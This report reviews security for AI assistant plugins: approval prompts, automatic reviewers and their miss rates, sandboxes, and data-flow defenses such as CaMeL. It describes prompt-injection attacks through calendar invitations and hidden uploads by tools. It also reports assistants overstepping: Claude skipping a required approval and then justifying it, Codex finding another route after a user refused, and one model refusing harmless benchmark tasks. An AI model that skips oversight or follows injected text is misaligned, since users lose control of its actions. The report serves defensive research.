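None of these studies measured how ordinary users read the real warnings they see when they install a plugin. Felt and colleagues tested phone permissions, Akhawe and Felt tested browser warnings, and Li and colleagues designed their own warnings about an assistant's work. Song and colleagues built an imitation directory that did not reproduce a vendor's installation screen, and most of its users were specialists. Ma and colleagues could draw only on what people chose to write.

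The Android results are probably the closest guide, and they suggest that most people will skip a routine list of permissions. But users may be more careful when giving an assistant access to their whole computer than when installing a free coupon app, or less careful if they trust the company that makes the assistant.

The studies also don't cover attacks that combine plugins. Nobody asked participants whether connecting a calendar could let a stranger run commands through another plugin.

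In a good test, researchers would show people the actual screens from products such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT, but leave out the warning for one group. They would record whether the others looked at the warning, then ask everyone what a stranger's email could cause the assistant to do. They would also let people choose between full and limited access, since someone who understands the danger but still wants the plugin may have no reason to cancel. They would need to check some weeks later whether people had kept the limits.

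Vendors could do much of this research more easily than outsiders. Mozilla and Google learned how people responded to browser warnings by counting what consenting users did in everyday browsing. An assistant's vendor could count how many people cancel after a warning or choose narrower access, and publish the figures alongside the warning.

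## Whether approval prompts and automatic review protect users

After a plugin is installed, the one remaining chance to stop it from doing harm comes just before the assistant acts. Most products either ask the user for approval at that moment or have a second model decide.

Approval prompts make sense because the user knows what they wanted. The text of a command to delete a folder, for example, does not show whether the user wants the folder deleted. If the host enforces the prompt, it still works when a stranger's text has misled the model, because the model cannot approve the action itself. A prompt could have stopped the calendar attack on Claude Desktop.

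The argument for automatic review is that people get tired, and most cannot read a shell command. A model can check the five-hundredth action as closely as the first, and detect that a long line of code sends a password to an outside address. Automatic review also lets the assistant keep working while the user is away. But the reviewer is a language model too, so it may misjudge what the user wanted, and an attacker may find a way to mislead it.

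### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested approval prompts, automatic review, and rules that users set in advance. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some travel planning.

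The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading private messages. The experiment had no attacker to prompt these actions.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. Another 44 had automatic review. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten to the user. The remaining 35 began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. All the prompts described the action in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved.

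By Yan's counts, the people who had to approve or reject each action faced 238 overreach actions (34 × 7) and allowed 96, so they blocked 142, or 59.7%.

| Design | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked | Share blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 × 7 = 238 | 96 | 142 | 59.7% | 18 |
| Automatic review | 44 × 7 = 308 | 142 | 166 | 53.9% | 10 |
| Standing rules | 35 × 7 = 245 | 148 | 97 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

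These figures match Yan's table, which gives 59.6% and 53.9% for the first two designs. They also match the reported averages of 4.2, 3.8 and 2.8 blocked actions per person. After adjusting for the type and order of the actions, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the 20.1-point gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8.1 to 32.1 points.

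Even with the best design, people approved 40% of the assistant's overreach actions. Some of these were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and many users would find helpful. Excluding that call, they still approved 66 of the other 204 overreach actions (32%), and 12 people let the assistant read their private messages.

### Why standing rules did worst

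Most of the standing rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions triggered prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% among those who had to approve every action. Part of the gap could arise because cautious people who had chosen "never" would not have seen a prompt. That doesn't explain all of it, because across everyone in each group, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with standing rules and 12 of the 34 who approved every action.

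Yan's experiment cannot show why. People who had just written rules may have assumed that the system was already protecting them, much as some HAT-Lab participants felt safer after seeing warnings. Yan's participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts about things they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private information, although doing so would not have blocked any necessary actions, because both actions in that category were overreach. Participants could not have known this in advance. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones in other categories.

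In the automatic review group, overreach actions ran only when a person approved them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all seven overreach actions, but people approved them 46% of the time. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions: booking the ride to the airport, binning a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to judge the model's general accuracy.

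Participants had none of their own money or messages at stake, so they may have been less careful than at home. But the task was in some ways easier than real use. It lasted about 11 minutes, the prompts were readable, and seven of the 18 actions deserved a refusal. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

### How people approve in everyday work

Real assistants mostly ask permission for harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

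A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding assistant Codex approves about 99% of the actions it examines, because most of them are fine. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they dislike it, even if they see no danger in it.

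Many people arrange not to be asked for approval, which is clearer evidence of approval fatigue. By August, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which in practice allows almost anything.

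jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. The rate of interrupting Claude also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users tend to interrupt when something seems unusual.

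These users seem to have replaced approving each step with watching the work. Watching is a reasonable way to catch a long task going in the wrong direction, but it gives much less protection against an attack that takes seconds, such as the one that leaked a developer's key through a Slack preview.

### What developers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

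About three-quarters of the respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access.

This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it protects poorly against prompt injection. People grant read access most easily, and an attack can begin with read access alone, as it did with the calendar connector in LayerX's attack.

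Refusing a request may not protect the user either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Assistants often look for alternatives after a refusal, but a user who refuses one command may have meant to rule out other ways of doing the same thing.

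In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September and asked about seven types of action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), the category that includes most plugins.

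Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with approval prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their assistants wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers review code after it is written, with the changes on the screen, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that has not happened yet and may leave no trace in the code.

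Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving coding assistants, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used assistants. The survey cannot show that awareness causes carelessness, but it is evidence against the hope that better-informed users will read prompts more closely.

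Both surveys rely on self-reports, and approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable. Researchers have to show people a dangerous request to find out whether they would catch it.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm.)

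The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, blocked 937 (89%) when Anthropic later gave it the same commands.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked in this experiment only to 943. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands, about one in ten.

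Anthropic has an interest in that result because auto mode lets customers leave Claude running for longer, and the company does not publish the commands. Paid testers had little reason to protect an environment that was not theirs. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. Song's interviewees described the same habit.

Yan's participants did far better, blocking about 60% of overreach when every action needed their approval. Their only task was to supervise an assistant, and they read plain descriptions of its actions, more than a third of which were overreach. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and saw one bad command among dozens of routine ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but together they suggest that prompts work best when they are rare, readable and often worth refusing.

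### How automatic review decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can read and search files, or edit files inside the project folder, without review. The reviewing model checks shell commands, web requests and plugin calls, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes tool results so that text from a hostile web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. It also removes Claude's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. Anthropic's injection probes check the tool results separately and can warn Claude.

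The review has two stages. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, set to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision. If the model blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The second stage greatly reduces the number of harmless actions blocked, but it also causes the reviewer to miss more dangerous ones. With the filter alone, Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had gone beyond a request. With both stages, it wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

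In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably" a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

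The reviewer could make this kind of mistake in the calendar attack. It would see a request to check some events and "take care of it", followed by a command to download and run code, but not the text of the invitation. It would probably block the command, because Anthropic's default rules require it to block code from untrusted sources. But it might treat the vague phrase "take care of it" as permission.

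### Published error rates

Anthropic's later tests produced lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to real coding sessions and shared some that worked with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement was not limited to examples Anthropic had seen.

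BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with much less favourable results. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which things it was allowed to change sat next to things it was not. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation and missed the other 115 (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions (19.8%).

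For the 160 actions that reached the reviewing model, the miss rate was 70.3%. This implies that the model missed 64 actions and the other 51 missed actions never reached it. A better reviewer could not have stopped those 51, because Claude Code does not submit every action for review. The test was designed to find boundary cases where auto mode fails, so these rates do not indicate how it performs in ordinary work, but they do show how much auto mode depends on a clear request.

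| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions by employees | Does not apply | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of going beyond a request | 17% | Does not apply |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% | Does not apply |
| Anthropic: commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% | Does not apply |
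| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| BestHub: 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

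OpenAI introduced a similar feature for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether to approve actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the agent should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations and searching for login details.

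Combining a reviewer with a sandbox is sound, because the sandbox still limits the assistant when no action is sent to the reviewer. The protection is weaker for plugins. OpenAI says a plugin's tool call goes to the reviewer if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval. As with ChatGPT's prompts, a false label from the developer might keep a harmful call from reaching the reviewer.

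In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

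### What the settings did in five products

Users can rely on approval prompts or automatic review only if they know which one they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested this in late May and early June with Claude, Claude Cowork (which works with files on the user's computer), Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They created new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop programs access to a folder, and tried the same tasks under each setting. They then revoked the access and checked whether it had ended.

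Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting for email drafts was "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the call was marked as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

An unwanted draft does little damage, since nobody receives it. But the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to require a prompt, and nothing on the screen indicated that Claude could skip it. When the researchers asked why it had, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, though the log leaves little doubt that Claude skipped the prompt. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

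In Claude Cowork, users could not revoke a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end this access only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by removing the program.

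In chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where it controlled a browser on a remote computer, the researchers found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. Codex was the most transparent about automatic review, which was off by default and had its own switch, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

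At least one of these products has since changed substantially. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users therefore no longer have to read a browser log to learn about automatic review. The announcement does not mention the "Needs approval" setting or a way to withdraw Cowork's access to a folder, so both problems may remain.

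The change also brings automatic review to many people who do not write code. Anthropic's published data on auto mode come from Claude Code and include no miss rate for an assistant that reads a stranger's email and then changes a calendar or shares a document.

### A remembered boundary instead of "always allow"

"Always allow" usually covers every call to the named tool. A user who grants it to a file search tool so the assistant can find a price list also allows searches of every other folder the tool can reach. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) propose ConLeash, a program that runs between the assistant and its MCP servers, checks each call and remembers narrower permissions.

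For every call, ConLeash records where the data comes from, where it will go, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. Together these four properties form the call's boundary. A later call can run without a prompt if all four of its properties fall within a single boundary the user has already allowed.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer a customer's question about a product. When the assistant tries to search for prices, ConLeash lets the user allow searches in the current file only or in the whole sales folder. The user picks the folder, so further searches there run without interruption. If the assistant tries to search the user's home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again, and the user can refuse or widen the boundary.

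Users can also write firm rules in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one tool to the next, so it can block the transfer even if the assistant compresses the file first. This tracking addresses some of the risk of combining plugins, which permissions for single tools don't cover.

A language model labels each call, and a conventional program then applies the rules. This makes the decision predictable when the labels are right, but they are sometimes wrong. Yan had the same problem when using Claude Sonnet 5 to sort MCP tools by their consequences, based on their names, descriptions and arguments. In simulations of a "never" rule, 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped got through.

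Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, totaling 3,538 steps. It made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps. It got every step right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one server, but in only 82.6% of those that used several. Some of the errors in multi-server sequences were only unnecessary prompts.

A language model generated the sequences from descriptions of real servers, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating their own permission system. The result is good evidence that ConLeash applies its rules consistently, but it does not show that the boundaries match what users would want.

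The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, they identified 291 that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and ordinary "always allow" permissions caught none. Auto mode is designed to flag actions that are risky in themselves, so it wasn't built to catch most of the 291, many of which may have been harmless. If each of the 278 had led to a prompt, developers would have seen an average of five or six per session, few enough that they might read them.

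ConLeash allows a tool call without asking if it falls within a permission the user has already given. In a study with 16 people who already used AI assistants, it allowed 41.9% of tool calls this way. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. ConLeash also enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote in their own words, failing on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

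A short study of 16 people can show that users understand and like the choices, but not whether they would still read the prompts after a month. ConLeash also has to prompt the user whenever the assistant reaches a new boundary, and Yan's participants often approved requests at that point.

ConLeash's design assumes that MCP servers are honest, if sometimes faulty. It labels a call based on the tool's specification and arguments, without seeing the code behind the tool. So when an assistant calls the PDF converter that secretly uploads files, ConLeash could label the call harmless and let it run under a permission the user had limited to one folder.

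## What narrower access would cost in usefulness

Approval prompts and automatic review both rely on a person or a model judging an action correctly just before it happens. Other limits work even if nobody is paying attention, but they make plugins less useful, because a limit that blocks an attacker also blocks any legitimate task that needs the same access. This loss matters to the argument over design, since few people would call a plugin defective for lacking a limit that would make it useless.

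### Limits that hold without the user's attention

The simplest limit is to leave dangerous tools off until a task needs them. Desktop Commander, the extension that ran the attacker's commands in LayerX's calendar attack, could be off in every new conversation until the user turned it on. This takes the user a click or two, but it gives no protection while the tool is on.

A host could also refuse to load a tool that reads strangers' text in the same conversation as a tool that runs commands. Text in a calendar invitation could then not directly trigger a shell command. But users would have to carry information between conversations themselves, which is largely the kind of work assistants are meant to spare them.

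Narrow account permissions can be just as blunt. Read-only access to a calendar stops a hijacked assistant from cancelling meetings, but it also stops the assistant from moving them when the user asks. Rules about individual tool calls can be more precise. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports results for one such system, *Progent*, on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. With an assistant running GPT-4o, *Progent* cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

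Anthropic limits which files and network addresses Claude Code can reach from its sandbox. The file limits protect system files, and the network limits stop a hijacked Claude from sending data out. Data can still leave by a permitted route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can make the assistant put private data in a plausible message.

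Data-flow rules address that gap by tracking where each piece of information came from and restricting where it may go. A file system can also hold an assistant's changes until the user accepts them, which makes many mistakes reversible but doesn't prevent them.

### One calendar task under four designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find clashing meetings in next week's calendar, move the less important ones and tell the people affected. Desktop Commander is installed and runs without approval prompts. One invitation, from a stranger, contains an instruction to download and run a program. The table covers the case where the model follows the instruction.

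| Design | Where the attack fails | Legitimate work lost | What the user must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command tool off by default | The assistant has no tool that can run the program | None for this task | When to turn the tool on, and what the assistant may read while it is on |
| Sandbox around the command plugin | At the download, if the address is not allowed; otherwise when the program tries to open files outside its folder | Commands that need other folders or addresses, such as saving an agenda to a shared drive | Which folders and addresses to allow |
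| Data-flow control | The assistant planned its actions before reading the invitation, and running a program was not one of them | Jobs that appear only in the calendar entries, such as sending a colleague some figures before a meeting | How precisely to word the request, and which data may go to whom |
| File changes held for review | When the program tries to read private files, if the user refuses, or when the user rejects its changes | Very little | Whether to allow access to each new location, and which changes to keep |

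Turning off the command-line tool while the assistant reads calendar invitations is the simplest design and one of the best for moving meetings, since that task doesn't require a command line. It would suit a programmer less well if the calendar also held reminders to run a weekly script, because the tool would then have to be on while the assistant read the invitations.

The sandbox's protection depends heavily on which addresses it allows. LayerX's attacker kept the code in a public repository, and a developer might well have allowed the site that hosted it. The code would then run, but it could damage or steal only what was in the sandbox.

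None of these designs fully protects the calendar. The assistant needs permission to move meetings, so text written by a stranger might cause it to move the wrong one. Holding file changes for review would not help, because the calendar is in an online account.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the best-known data-flow system for assistants. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant's work between two models, so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text.

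Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
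3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An attacker who posts in the channel cannot make the assistant delete files, because the program has no such step. But the attacker might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so CaMeL also needs a policy. A policy that blocks messages to any address from an untrusted source would also block the legitimate message to Bob, whose address came from the same channel.

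### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues published newer figures. They divided each assistant into a coordinator and several specialist agents, such as ones for email, calendar and files, and ran CaMeL on each. Every model attempted 97 harmless tasks and 949 tasks that contained an attack.

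| Model | Harmless tasks completed, unprotected | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

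Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised them as a security benchmark. Of the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% when unprotected and 84.4% with CaMeL.

With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lost 13 of the 97 harmless tasks and stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. CaMeL could still be useful for strong models, because its separation does not depend on the model recognising an attack, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model may succeed where the benchmark's attacks failed. But a user who has never seen an attack succeed would notice only the lost tasks.

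Stronger models tend to lose less usefulness, though not reliably. On a second benchmark, covering industrial equipment maintenance, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5.4 percentage points and Fable 5's by 21.4.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had not included a necessary step when it wrote the program. An ordinary assistant can open a document, find that it needs another and fetch that too. With CaMeL, it can do so only if the program already includes the second fetch. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to every tool description. Plugin developers would have to do the same, and many of their descriptions are already incomplete.

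These tests left out CaMeL's policies, so they measured only how much usefulness is lost by separating the plan from the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with and without policies, using GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks with three attempts at each. It completed 32 of 48 attempts without policies and 18 with them. One of 240 completed attack runs succeeded without policies, and none of 231 with them. For this model, the policies blocked far more legitimate work than attacks.

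CaMeL's results also vary with how researchers set it up. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

### Cheaper data-flow systems

Garby and colleagues built their own system, Randori, in which a plan can explicitly accept a piece of untrusted data for a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking attempts with its rules on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Computer-checked proofs show that the interpreter tracks data correctly, but a plan that accepts the wrong data can still let an attack through.

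TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), checks the code an assistant writes before running it. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and stopped every attack but one. In that case, the assistant booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended a different one. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

These results suggest that much of the usefulness lost with CaMeL is due to its particular design, and that data-flow control could let assistants stay considerably more useful. The evidence for Randori is still narrow because its evaluation covered only banking tasks.

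### What data-flow control does not cover

Both successful attacks on Randori came from a task in which the user asked the assistant to read a file and make a payment according to its instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about where data came from can distinguish the original file from the altered one, because the user wants the assistant to follow the instructions in the file in both cases. Asking an assistant to "take care of" whatever is in a calendar creates much the same problem.

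An attacker can also influence which part of an approved plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for assistants that operate a screen. The assistants' plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker could get the assistant to click an advertisement disguised as one. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, because a plan for using a screen has to anticipate far more situations than a plan for calling tools.

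Text can lose its label as untrusted when one assistant passes it to another. In Peters-Gill's tests, every attack that got past CaMeL worked this way. The coordinator put untrusted text into its message to a specialist, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction. When the researchers sent the data separately, no attacks succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate on harmless tasks fell further, to 66.0%.

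CaMeL's tracking of secret data can miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a program that marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the mark, so CaMeL does not label it as secret, even though it shows that the balance is not low.

CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions and cannot see what happens inside a tool, so it would miss an undisclosed upload like the PDF converter's.

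### The 290 reports of mishandled files

Assistants can mishandle files even when no attacker is involved, which is another reason to limit what they can do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding assistants mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's catalogue of software flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

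Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

They traced the causes to the model, the host program and the user. One report could have several causes.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main causes |
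|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Took the wrong action (130), did not follow the user's instructions (56), obeyed an injected instruction (21) |
| Host program | 218 | Safeguards failed (147), fixed rules did not suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Had approved everything in advance (80), saw a prompt that did not reveal the effects (31) |

Only 21 reports, or about 7%, involved prompt injection. Far more often, the assistant made a mistake. One was supposed to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which the character normally stands for. Better resistance to injection would not have prevented this, but a sandbox or an undo function could have limited the damage.

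The reports cannot show how often assistants damage files, since people rarely post about sessions that went well. They may also undercount injections, because victims often do not notice a quiet theft. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss.

### A file system with an undo function

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an assistant's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the assistant sees which files have changed and can restore an earlier state. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's permission before a command opens files in a location the user has not yet allowed. The permission request shows the file's name, which is easier to judge than a long command.

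The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them.

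On 112 routine file tasks, the measured costs were low:

| Measure | Claude Code | Claude Code with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 98% | 99% |
| Times the user had to respond, per task | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Reading and writing files took almost no longer than usual. In a larger test, which built the core of the Linux operating system, the main delay was an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to save more than 100,000 files.

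These results are promising for handling accidents, but they do not show that people would review the changes well. In the routine tasks, a program approved every access request. The projects in the damage tests had at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. After a long session, a user might accept hundreds of changes as carelessly as people approve commands.

### What products limit by default

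Products differ widely in what they restrict by default. The table combines current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic with Zhong's comparison of six coding assistants.

| Product | Sandbox for shell commands by default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | On, usually limited to the project folder, with no network access | Asks to run the command outside the sandbox |
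| Cursor | On | Asks to run the command outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code | Off | If the user has turned it on, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, usually after approval |
| Gemini CLI | Off, but available | Depends on the user's settings |
| GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Off, but available | Depends on the user's settings |
| OpenCode | None | Does not apply |

OpenAI therefore gives Codex users a technical limit by default, while Claude Code users have to turn on a sandbox themselves. That sandbox covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers and hooks still run with the user's full access, so it would not confine a plugin like Desktop Commander. To confine everything together, Anthropic tells users to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar enclosure.

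Claude Code's sandbox is also unavailable on Windows unless the user runs the program in a Linux environment. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 assistants. As of April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 15 used approval prompts, but none offered data-flow rules that let users label data as trusted or untrusted. They attribute this partly to how poorly such labels match the way people think about their work.

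### Whether users switch the limits off

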